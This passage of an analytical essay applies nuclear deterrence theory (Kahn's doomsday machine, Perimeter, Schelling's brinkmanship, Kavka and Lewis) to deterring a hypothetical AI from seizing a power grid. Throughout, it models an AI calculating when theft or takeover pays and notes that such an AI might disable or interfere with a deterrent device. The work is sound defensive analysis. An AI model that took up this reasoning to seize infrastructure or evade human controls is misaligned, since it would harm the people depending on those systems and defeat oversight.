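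Kahn expected the Soviets to hurry to build a machine and publish a code of their own. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Many people, he wrote, would regard building one as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and some would find it even worse than an attack.

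A code against expropriation would be at least as difficult to write. Five nuclear explosions are hard to mistake, but a computer guarding the grid would have to distinguish a fraudulent takeover of a power company from a legitimate one. If the code covered only large and obvious seizures, the AI could take one substation at a time, but if it also covered small ones, a minor fraud such as a forged invoice might trigger a blackout across a continent.

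Kahn compared both devices with a "Homicide Pact Machine", in which each side arranges to destroy the other automatically if attacked. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, but also the great advantage that people would be killed by the other side's equipment instead of their own, which he said practical people prefer. Humans who had wired their own grid with explosives would not have this advantage.

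### What "Dr. Strangelove" adds

Stanley Kubrick took the name and idea of the doomsday machine from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). As Daniel Ellsberg recounts in *Omnicide*, the Soviet leader in the film installs one before telling the world about it. A rogue American commander then sends a bomber without the president's permission, and a single nuclear explosion sets the machine off.

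Two things go wrong. The Americans don't know about the machine, so it cannot influence anyone's decision. And an officer who was never supposed to be able to order an attack orders one, so the machine punishes a whole planet for one person's act. Telling the Americans earlier would have fixed the first problem and might have made them guard their bombers more closely, but it could not have guaranteed that every officer would obey.

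A similar difficulty could arise with several AIs. If one AI seized a power station against the wishes of the others, an automatic device would wreck the grid for all of them. This would give them a reason to police each other beforehand, but the threat would work only to the extent that they were able to do so.

Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner and colleague of Kahn's, argues that America and Russia each ended up with a doomsday machine. Their arsenals could put enough smoke into the stratosphere to ruin harvests worldwide and starve nearly everyone. But these systems include people as well as machines, and somebody still has to decide to launch. Even Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", was only semi-automatic.

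### How removing the choice makes the threat believable

In the version of Thompson's game of theft and sanctions with a ruinous sanction, the AI could steal and gain 100, because humans would rather lose 100 to the theft than 400 by wrecking the grid. A doomsday machine changes this by removing the humans' choice.

If humans can install a device that always fires after a theft, they first decide whether to install it, and the AI moves last. With the device in place, the AI gets 40 from trade and −50 from theft, so it trades. Humans foresee this and install the device, because they get 50 with it and −100 without it. Neither side ever has to act against its own interests, so the threat meets Selten's standard of subgame perfection. Humans do better because the device removes their option not to retaliate.

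The device deters the AI only if the AI knows about it and believes that humans can't switch it off. Humans with a hidden switch will use it after a theft, so an AI that suspects a switch faces the original game again. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the device exists and works, and a 70% chance that a working device has no switch. It then puts the chance of losing the grid after a theft at 56%, which deters it because the threshold with these payoffs is 40%. If both estimates fall to 60%, the combined chance is only 36%, and the AI steals.

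With a doomsday machine, doubts about whether the threat would be carried out depend on engineering and secrecy rather than human resolve. This is an improvement if humans can prove how the device works, but an AI that learns enough to be convinced might also learn how to interfere with it.

Finally, the AI must believe the device won't fire if it behaves. Suppose the device responds to 60% of thefts, so that stealing is worth 10 to the AI, while trade with no false triggers is worth 40. If the device also had a one-in-three chance of firing during honest trade, leaving the AI with the same −50, trade would be worth only 10 too, and the AI would have no reason to prefer it. A device that fires too readily therefore endangers humans and weakens the deterrence meant to justify it.

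People who worry about mistakes will want some way to stop the device, but an AI will discount the threat if it knows they have one. Raising the threshold, as Kahn did by requiring five explosions instead of one, makes mistakes rarer, but an enemy that knows the threshold also knows how much it can do without setting the device off.

### How often the device could be allowed to go wrong

Some illustrative figures show how reliable a doomsday machine would have to be. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an AI takes over, the device lowers this to 0.5%, and takeover and firing are both total losses for humans. The device prevents 1.5 percentage points of yearly risk, but it might also fire when the AI has done nothing forbidden. It is therefore worth having only if the yearly chance of such a false trigger is below 1.5%.

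Small differences in the yearly chance of a false trigger add up over time. With no device, humans would have about a 36% chance of surviving 50 years. A device with a 1% yearly chance of a false trigger would raise that to 47%, but one with a 2% chance would lower it to 28%.

The bar is stricter if takeover would leave humans something, as it might if the AI preferred taxing people to taking everything they have. In the table below, firing is still a total loss, but takeover may not be. The answer then also depends on whether the device fires in the 0.5% of years when the AI tries to take over despite it, because humans lose everything if it fires but only what the AI takes if it fails.

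| Share of their wealth and welfare humans lose in a takeover | Highest acceptable yearly chance of a false trigger, if the device fires in the remaining takeovers | The same, if it fails to fire in them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| 25% | None | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, even a device that works perfectly doesn't reduce humans' expected loss. It replaces a 2% chance of losing a quarter of everything with a 0.5% chance of losing all of it, which is equally bad on average. Any chance of a false trigger therefore makes humans worse off.

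Humans could accept a higher chance of a false trigger if firing the device would be less bad than takeover. If they would lose everything in a takeover but only half of what they have if the device fired, they could accept up to a 3% chance of a false trigger each year. This favours a device that wrecks a power grid over one that kills everybody, as long as it deters the AI equally well.

It would be hard to show that any device met these standards. Engineers could run a copy with no explosives attached and count how often it would have fired by mistake. Even if it never did, they would need almost 200 years of testing to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an accidental firing was below 1.5%. They could run 200 copies for a year instead, but the copies would share the same programming errors and would all miss the kind of event that happens once a century.

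The 0.5% figure is just as uncertain. It should include any attacks the device provokes, such as an AI's attempt to seize the grid before humans finish wiring it. Kahn's point about provocation suggests that such attacks could make up a large part of the total.

People may be even more averse to accidents than this kind of calculation implies. Kahn asked people to choose between a system that no enemy could destroy but that had a 1% risk of starting a war by accident, and one that was secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Wohlstetter notes that most chose the vulnerable one. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how likely they thought a clever attack was, which we don't know, but a government that proposed a doomsday device would probably face the same reaction.

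### Whether people could do without the machine

A doomsday machine is necessary only if sensible people can't be relied on to carry out the threat themselves. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers argued about whether sensible people would do so. Perhaps if it makes sense to adopt a threat, it also makes sense to carry it out. In that case, an AI that knew this would believe the threat even without a machine to carry it out.

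The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought it did not. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978), he imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race. Kavka stipulates that the attack and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and that the retaliation would do no more, or not much more, than the attack.

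He then assumes that when so much is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries little or no risk of their doing something inherently evil. It follows that the nation should form the intention to retaliate, even though acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts the principle, obvious to most people, that it is wrong to intend to do what you know is wrong.

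Kavka argues that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it works, it prevents the situation in which anyone would act on it. So someone can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

Kavka's next conclusion explains why a machine might be useful. A rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, even by making a vow, because they would know they had conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To deter the attack, they would have to become a worse person, perhaps through a programme of re-education that left them caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka notes that a defender could instead hand the decision to vengeful people or to machines programmed to retaliate, and a machine would let good people make the threat while remaining good.

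Removing the choice to retaliate would not make the builders of a doomsday machine blameless if it fired. Kavka distinguishes a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, accepting the risk of killing someone by accident, from a mild youth who joins a violent gang and may later kill someone on purpose. The builders are like the driver in accepting the risk of a false trigger. But if the machine fires as designed, it kills people exactly when its builders meant it to, which looks much closer to killing on purpose.

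Some philosophers reject the first step. Anthony Kenny, among others, argued that because it would be wrong to retaliate, it is also wrong to intend to, so deterrence that requires this intention is immoral even if it succeeds. *Deterrence and Deontology* calls this the "Deontologist's Argument" and rejects it, while holding that there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence. Kavka replies that Kenny considers only the act of retaliation and ignores how the intention helps prevent it. That seems right where the stakes are high enough, though it depends heavily on how likely the intention is to work. Kavka made this condition explicit in a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, which requires the relevant probabilities and amounts of harm to substantially favour having the intention. The calculation about false triggers is the same kind of test.

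David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka about the last step. In a 1984 paper he argued that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out, even when doing so leaves you worse off at the time. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

With the payoffs above, humans who are sure to wreck the grid after a theft can expect 50, because the AI will trade, while humans who would back down can expect −100. The first policy is better, and it includes wrecking the grid after a theft. Gauthier thought that somebody who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. If he was right, and if the AI knew that humans reasoned this way, the humans would not need a doomsday device.

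David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), working partly from a preliminary version of Gauthier's paper. He agreed with most of it but saw no inconsistency in approving of the policy and condemning the act of retaliation. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be right while the other is wrong. He thought it sad that doing the right thing might cause somebody to do the wrong thing if deterrence fails.

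Lewis also considered an argument for Gauthier's view. Intending to do something requires some desire that would move you to do it, and once you have that desire, acting on it serves one of your ends. Lewis answered that this makes the action rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with nearly everything else you want.

Lewis has the stronger argument. Gauthier shows that it is advantageous to be the sort of person who carries out threats, which Lewis and Kavka both accept, but he doesn't show that someone whose grid has been stolen has any reason to choose −400 over −100. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* similarly describes retaliation as harm inflicted "for no useful purpose since it comes only after deterrence has failed". Gauthier could still be right about how some people would behave. But the threat would deter an AI only if it expected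 humans to retaliate when their own hospitals were at stake, and an argument that divides philosophers is unlikely to persuade it that they would.

### Lewis's doubts about the real case

Lewis also thought the paradox was irrelevant to actual nuclear policy. It assumes that the president would know retaliation was useless, but just after a nuclear attack he would not know how much of his country was left or what the enemy could still do. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or help to stop the war. Lewis concluded that American forces could intend to retaliate only if and to the extent that it was right, and that this would deter the Soviets perfectly well without anyone intending useless revenge.

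Kavka and Kenny objected that a worse threat remained in the background, since America surely intended to answer an all-out attack with one of its own. Lewis replied that no one under attack could tell that the attack was all-out.

Lewis's argument partly carries over to the grid. After a seizure, wrecking the grid might still disable the AI, so humans could not be sure it was pointless. But Lewis was confident in the nuclear threat because even a restrained counterattack would be terrifying. A restrained response to an AI might be a court order or a local power cut, so if humans did only what seemed right at the time, the AI would have much less to fear than the Soviets did.

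The uncertainty that Lewis describes also counts against automatic devices. A doomsday machine can only follow a rule written years earlier, so it can't take account of what happens on the day as a person could, including signs that the attack is a mistake or that the enemy is willing to stop. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming an intention, so the machine does avoid the paradox, but it removes the judgement that he thought made retaliation defensible.

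### Automatic degradation

The closest modern counterpart to the doomsday machine appears in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026), which is about relations between states. Patell and Guest worry that other countries might attack the United States to keep it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. To reassure them, the United States could commit not to use that power to threaten their survival. One of the more speculative ways to do this is automatic degradation, a mechanism that would lock or destroy some of America's own key assets if the country launched a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

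Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that automatically cuts the power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. A switch could also lock weapons, financial systems or AI systems, either permanently or for a fixed time. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party to the agreement reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

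The mechanism threatens the country that installs it, to keep that country from attacking others. It would therefore not deter an AI from stealing, and an AI that no state controlled would not be breaking America's promise. But a device meant to punish theft by an AI would face many of the same design problems.

One risk is forged signals. A rival that wanted to cripple American data centres could try to fake the evidence of a first strike and let the mechanism do the damage. Patell and Guest point out that this differs from fooling a weapon that stays locked until an enemy attacks, where the enemy would try to hide an attack. Faking a signal is often harder, because it may require forging a message that looks authentic, while hiding one may only require jamming. For physical sensors such as radar and seismometers, though, creating a false reading may be easier than suppressing a real one.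 The more damage the mechanism would do, the more certain a country would want to be that nobody could forge the signal.

Anyone who wanted a blackout, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group, could also exploit a device that guarded the grid against an AI. They could trigger the device by making it look as though an AI had attacked the power stations, without attacking the stations themselves.

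Overrides raise the same dilemma as the off switch on a doomsday machine. If America could cancel the penalty, a government powerful enough to launch a first strike might also be able to escape the consequences, but without an override a false alarm might be disastrous. The Iranian arrangement let the Security Council stop the sanctions from returning, but Patell and Guest are unsure whether this kind of mechanism should include a similar provision. A temporary lock would reduce the harm from a mistake but also weaken the penalty. They also worry that a penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made enormously rich.

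America could also build replacement systems that the mechanism didn't cover, though the cost would discourage this a little. Patell and Guest suggest, more speculatively, that the trigger could cover attempts to build such systems, so that training an AI without the lock would set off the penalty. This resembles the first paragraph of Kahn's imaginary criminal codes, and it would require the sensors to detect secret construction projects as well as attacks. An AI could similarly escape a rigged grid by building unrigged power stations.

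## How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, would have let the Soviets launch a nuclear counterattack after their leaders were dead, hence its nickname, the "Dead Hand". It addressed a different problem from Kahn's doomsday machine, though people often describe it as a real one. Kahn's machine suits a threatener who might lose his nerve, while the Soviet leaders were more worried that an American strike would kill them before they could give the order.

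### The fear of decapitation

David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s Soviet leaders came to fear a decapitating strike, which is an attack on a country's leadership. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet political leadership a target, and American officials leaked that part so that the Soviets would know. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

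The records Hoffman found suggest that this fear was more than propaganda. In the third quarter of 1983, a high-level Soviet commission on the arms industry held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that a Soviet government commission recommended in the late 1960s planning to absorb an American attack and retaliate with whatever survived. This plan could tolerate huge losses of weapons. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But the surviving missiles would be useless if the leadership was lost and nobody else could order a launch.

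Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later reached the same conclusion using computer models. Hoffman wrote in an obituary for West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich realised the command system was more important and more vulnerable than the rockets and warheads.

### From the switch to the command rockets

The fullest accounts describe five steps:

1. **Leaders switch the system on.** In peacetime, Soviet equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. In a crisis the leaders could send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This connected the equipment and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, if certain conditions were met.
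2. **Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.** ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
3. **The system checks whether the leaders are still in contact.** The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), an American public broadcaster, explained that if the link to the defence ministry still worked, the system would shut itself off.
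4. **Authority passes to duty officers.** Hoffman describes three or four of them in a concrete sphere deep underground. They had a checklist with three questions. Had somebody switched the system on? Had they lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders? Was there evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers were yes, they could launch.
5. **Command rockets take off.** These carried radio transmitters and would fly over the missile fields, broadcasting launch orders directly to the missiles below.

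The sources disagree about who could take the first step. Hoffman says the Soviet leader could, while Nicholas Thompson says it was somebody in the defence ministry. Podvig thinks it required a conference call that included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. He also points out that the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence of an attack to send the preliminary command, because it did not launch anything.

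The last step bypassed ordinary missile crews, who were not entirely reliable. Beudot, citing Hoffman's book in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, reports that in earlier exercises many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to check it. With Perimeter, a few people in one bunker could launch the surviving missiles without anyone else's cooperation. They couldn't change their minds afterwards, because there was "no recalling the command rockets when launched", according to Hoffman's book as quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*.

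The bunker's location is uncertain. In the Daily Kos interview, Hoffman put it in a small town outside Moscow, but Beudot puts it in the Ural Mountains. *Doomsday Now* (Williams, 2009) also names a mountain in the Urals and quotes the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as calling the site there the critical link in the dead hand's communications. There may have been several sites, since Podvig mentions several backup command centres.

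### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the Soviets practised a launch through Perimeter by firing two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked the missiles, but the exercise looked like a routine test. Blair (1993) revealed its purpose in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article for the New York Times.

According to Blair, the general staff started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles and allowed the station to operate on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. From space, the rocket relayed the order to a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

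This is good evidence that the fifth step worked, but much weaker evidence about the second, third and fourth, because no nuclear weapons had gone off for the sensors to detect and the general staff was alive and running the exercise. American intelligence had seen only the two launches. The rest of the account came from Blair's interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, though American officials confirmed some key details.

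### Whether people made the final decision

Blair's article made Perimeter sound almost fully automatic. Once the general staff had activated the radio station, electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications, and the equipment would then put together and transmit a launch order. Blair added that a small team had to be present in the bunker to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", though in his account they seem to have had nothing to decide.

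Yarynich was a communications specialist who spent ten days in November 1983 trying to get a radio signal out of a flooded tunnel under the Urals. His superiors assigned him to Perimeter in 1984. He thought the officers did have a decision to make. Beudot, again drawing on Hoffman's book, reports that he regarded them as a "last layer of sanity". He believed they might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, because there would be no point if half the globe had already been wiped out.

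In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Hoffman also describes a system that left the last step to people. The Soviets planned a fully automatic version, but reconsidered and built a semi-automatic one. In the Daily Kos interview, he said they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Yarynich was one of Blair's sources, so Blair and Hoffman were partly reporting what the same man told them. Blair later used the word "semi-automatic" in the passage Williams quotes. His original article probably understated the role of the people in the bunker.

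But some later descriptions omit the human operators. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote that the system evaluated the situation and made decisions independently, according to a summary in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. The same site also reports claims that the designers considered such automatic sensors but never included them. A RAND study of how nuclear war might start inadvertently calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time orders from national leaders. That description is consistent with junior officers making the decision.

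The strongest evidence that people still made the final launch decision comes from Soviet documents that Podvig cites. In the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode for periods of high tension, but not enough leaders supported it, and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

Podvig acknowledges that we don't know how much freedom that person would have had. Hoffman suspected that a well-drilled crew would press the button once they had completed the checklist. If so, the crew would have provided little more protection than a computer following the same checklist.

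People are most useful when they notice something the designers did not anticipate. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to his superiors. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have been in a worse position to catch a false alarm. He would receive authority only after losing contact with his superiors, so he would have nobody to consult, and his only evidence might come from the system's own sensors.

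Perimeter required evidence of explosions as well as a broken communications link. Petrov's false alarm involved no explosions, so it could not have met these conditions. RAND nevertheless treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin. Blair thought it impossible to know how likely an accidental launch was, but he was sure the danger increased in a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to have switched the system on.

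### When it entered service and whether it still exists

The Russian government has confirmed that Perimeter exists but has disclosed almost nothing about how it works. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that its capabilities are officially unknown and that most of what people say about it is rumour. One rumour is that its central component runs on AI software.

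The dates come from a mixture of official statements, interviews and memoirs:

| Date | What reportedly happened | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Development began | Beudot, drawing on Hoffman's book |
| 1979–1982 | The Soviets tested the system | Timoshenko, in Russian Defense Policy |
| November 1984 | They fired a missile through a command rocket | Blair |
| 1985 | Perimeter entered service | Hoffman, in West Hawaii Today |
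| 1986 | Perimeter entered service | Russian defence ministry website, in Ryabikhin |
| June 1995 | It left service | Timoshenko, in Russian Defense Policy |
| 2011 | It was on combat duty | The commander of Russia's missile forces, in Ryabikhin |
| 2018 | It was working and had been improved | Viktor Yesin, a retired general, in Russian Defense Policy |

The 1985 and 1986 dates are close and may refer to different stages of the same process. The claim that Perimeter left service in 1995 is more important but weakly supported. Timoshenko attributed the withdrawal to American pressure under an arms-control treaty, a claim that Russian Defense Policy marks with a question mark. A serving commander's statement that the system was on duty in 2011 is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out a withdrawal in 1995, because the Russians could have brought the system back.

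Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Nicholas Thompson's sources told him in 2009 that it was in place but not on hair-trigger alert. Podvig warned in 2025 that Russia's current procedures may differ from the Soviet ones, and most of the detailed descriptions are of the Soviet version.

Yesin also pointed out that by the time Perimeter was needed, Russia would have few weapons left and could launch only those that had survived the first strike. This limit would apply to any version of the system, because Perimeter could deliver launch orders but had no way to protect the missiles.

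### Why the Soviets kept it secret

Soviet leaders did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, so it could not deter them. The fictional Soviet leader in *Dr. Strangelove* also kept his device secret. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, did not know about it. According to ABC News, when Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

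Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was utter stupidity, because such a system worked as a deterrent only if the adversary knew about it. But he and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet arms designer, also gave Nicholas Thompson the best explanation of how a secret Perimeter could still be useful, which is that it was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves.

Suppose Soviet radar operators report incoming missiles, but the report might be wrong, perhaps because of a flock of geese. The leaders have about ten minutes before impact. If they wait and the attack is real, they may die without retaliating, but launching immediately could start a nuclear war over a false alarm. With Perimeter, they can switch the system on and wait. If no explosions follow, nothing happens. If the attack is real, the officers in the bunker can retaliate for them.

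As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leaders think starting a war by mistake is as bad as being destroyed without retaliating. If waiting would certainly leave them unable to retaliate, they should launch as soon as they think the warning is more likely true than false. If Perimeter gives them a 90% chance of retaliating even after they are dead, waiting is much less risky, and they should launch only if they are at least 91% sure that the attack is real. Perimeter would have this effect even if the Americans did not know about it.

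This explanation is plausible but has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the leaders were otherwise likely to launch on warning. Beudot says this was Soviet policy before Perimeter, but Podvig, whose account is better documented, says that planners had considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. The normal procedure was to send the preliminary command and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders might not have responded to a single explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident. Perimeter would have made waiting safer, particularly once the Pershings arrived, but the Soviets had adopted the policy of waiting before they had the system.

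The other weakness is that restraining the Soviet leaders did not require secrecy. If the Soviets had announced Perimeter, it would have calmed their leaders just as well and might have deterred the Americans too. So the explanation shows why Perimeter was worth having even in secret, but not why the Soviets kept it secret.

Nicholas Thompson suggests two reasons the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were so secretive that they did not even tell their own arms negotiators about it, and they feared that if the Americans knew, they would find a way to disable, trick or destroy it. Hoffman also suspects that the Soviets feared an attack on the system, but admits he has no proof. Anyone who rigged a power grid to deter an AI would face the same difficulty, because an AI that knew about the system might find a way to disable it.

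Podvig's documents show that at least some Soviet officials wanted Perimeter to deter the Americans. The automatic mode they discussed in the 1980s would have included a warning to the enemy that it was active, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. Different officials probably wanted the system for different reasons, and those who wanted to announce it probably lost the argument.

Announcing Perimeter might not have worked anyway. Podvig recalls that Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. They might have dismissed Perimeter as a bluff, or taken it as a sign that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war. Hoffman still thinks the secrecy was dangerous, because American leaders could have attacked in the belief that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, with no way to find out beforehand if they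 were wrong.

### American counterparts

The Americans also worried about losing their leaders in a surprise attack. From the 1960s until 1991, the U.S. Air Force operated the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a small group of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack destroyed the normal links, the rockets could broadcast a recorded order to American forces. People still had to launch these rockets, and those who received the order had to carry it out, whereas Perimeter's command rockets could fire the missiles directly.

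The United States relied more on giving people authority to launch in advance. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions nearly match the Perimeter checklist. Blair called the arrangement America's version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people who could order a launch. The Americans also kept a command post in the air so that somebody could respond if Washington was destroyed. Nicholas Thompson considers the command post's effect not very different from Perimeter's, except that the Americans told the Soviets about it to deter them.

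In 2019 *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article by the American nuclear strategy specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed going further. They argued that America had designed much of its command system when an attack would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving enough time to react. Faster and stealthier missiles might now leave a president too little time. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses that leaders had approved beforehand, and direct the forces to carry them out.

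Critics replied that nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system, and that an enemy might be able to fool it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was otherwise keen to bring AI into the armed forces, also rejected the idea.

Perimeter gives another reason to doubt Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, which was to speed up the decision to match the speed of the attack. The Soviets were similarly short of time, but they responded by making it safer to decide later. America can do this too, because its missile submarines are hard to find and could retaliate long after an attack. If the weak point is that the president might die or lose contact with the submarines, a more durable chain of command would address it without relying on a computer to determine whether the country is under attack.

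### Being able to retaliate and wanting to

Perimeter improved the Soviets' ability to retaliate after a decapitating strike, but it did not give anyone a new reason to do so.

Suppose American planners had thought there was a 90% chance that surviving Soviet officers would want to retaliate, but only a 30% chance that an order would reach the missiles. They would have put the overall chance of retaliation at 27%. If they had then learned of Perimeter and raised the chance of an order getting through to 90%, their overall estimate would have tripled to 81%.

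The threat to wreck a power grid has the opposite problem. Humans might have a 90% chance of being able to blow up the grid, but the AI might see only a 5% chance that they would want to, which makes the overall chance 4.5%. Even a perfectly reliable dead hand that left the decision to people would raise it only to 5%, far below the 40% needed to deter the AI in the earlier example of the ruinous sanction.

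Perimeter might have slightly increased the willingness to retaliate by leaving the decision to officers in a bunker. They had trained to follow a checklist, and they could not negotiate with anyone outside, which removed one alternative to retaliating. But Yarynich, who knew the system well, thought they might refuse.

A Soviet-style dead hand would therefore help most against an AI that might kill or isolate the officials who could order the grid's destruction. If the AI quietly took control of the grid and left the government alive and in contact, the checklist's conditions would never be met, and the decision to destroy it would stay with the officials.

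## Threats that leave something to chance

A dead hand that leaves the decision to people works only if those people would choose ruin. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", from *The Strategy of Conflict*, requires them only to risk it. The threatener creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, and the target can end the risk by giving way. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to destroy both sides on purpose, but they might believe a threat to start a process that could end that way.

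Schelling illustrated threats that leave something to chance, most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966), with two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. If one falls, so does the other. One climber wants something and threatens to jump unless he gets it, but his partner has no reason to believe him. If he starts dancing on loose gravel near the edge, though, he could slip and kill them both without meaning to. His partner can take this threat seriously without believing that he wants to die.

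The brink in this picture is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the drop. If it were a sharp edge with firm ground beside it, a climber could stand an inch away in safety, so standing there would frighten nobody. The tactic became known as brinkmanship. *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* (Barash, 2020) traces the word to Adlai Stevenson, who in 1956 accused the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, of boasting about the tactic.

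### Lotteries and confusion

The simplest way to create such a risk is to run a deliberate lottery. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner sets it going, shows the Russians how it works, and can't stop it until they comply. If the daily chance is 1%, both sides face only a 1% risk of war if the target gives way on the first day, but a better than even chance if it holds out for 70 days.

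The box is a doomsday machine with only a small chance of triggering, and it would be just as hard to prove to an AI that nobody could switch it off. But humans might be more willing to activate it, since they would be accepting a small risk rather than certain ruin.

Risk can also come from confusion, such as false alarms, hasty decisions and subordinates who exceed their orders. This risk doesn't require a machine, because leaders in a crisis never control everything that happens. The threatener's position is "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Schelling argues that even an orderly government can't predict its own decisions in an emergency, since they may depend on who is in the room or whether somebody has finished a particular study.

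In a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener does not fully control whether the threat is carried out. If the threatener kept control and only tried to keep the enemy guessing, the enemy could predict the decision by backward induction. A government also can't create the risk just by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes war more likely, such as sending troops into a disputed area.

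A threat that leaves something to chance can stay credible after it is defied. If a government says it will certainly retaliate and then doesn't, people will doubt its next threat. But if it creates a 5% risk of war and no war follows, the other side has learned very little about whether the risk was real. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving one turn gives a player no reason to think the game is safe.

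### How much risk would work

The risk must be large enough to make the target give way and small enough for the threatener to accept. Suppose an AI has seized something. It gains *G* if it keeps it and there is no disaster, loses *L* if there is a disaster, and gets nothing if it gives way. If the risk of disaster is *r*, the AI's expected payoff from holding out is (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*. This is negative, and the AI does better by giving way, when *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

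The humans lose *H* if they concede and *D* if there is a disaster. If the AI gives way once they have run the risk, they lose nothing unless the disaster happens. With a probability *r* of disaster, they then lose *rD* on average by running the risk, which is less than *H* as long as *r* is below *H*/*D*.

The threat can work only if some level of risk is above the first limit and below the second. The figures below are illustrative and assume both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that each considers a 10% chance of losing 100 as bad as a certain loss of 10.

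| Case | *G* | *L* | *H* | *D* | AI gives way above | Humans will run up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster is terrible for both | 10 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 10% | 30% |
| Disaster barely hurts the AI | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 50% | 30% |
| Disaster is far worse for humans | 10 | 90 | 30 | 400 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Earlier game of theft, with the ruinous sanction | 60 | 90 | 150 | 450 | 40% | 33% |

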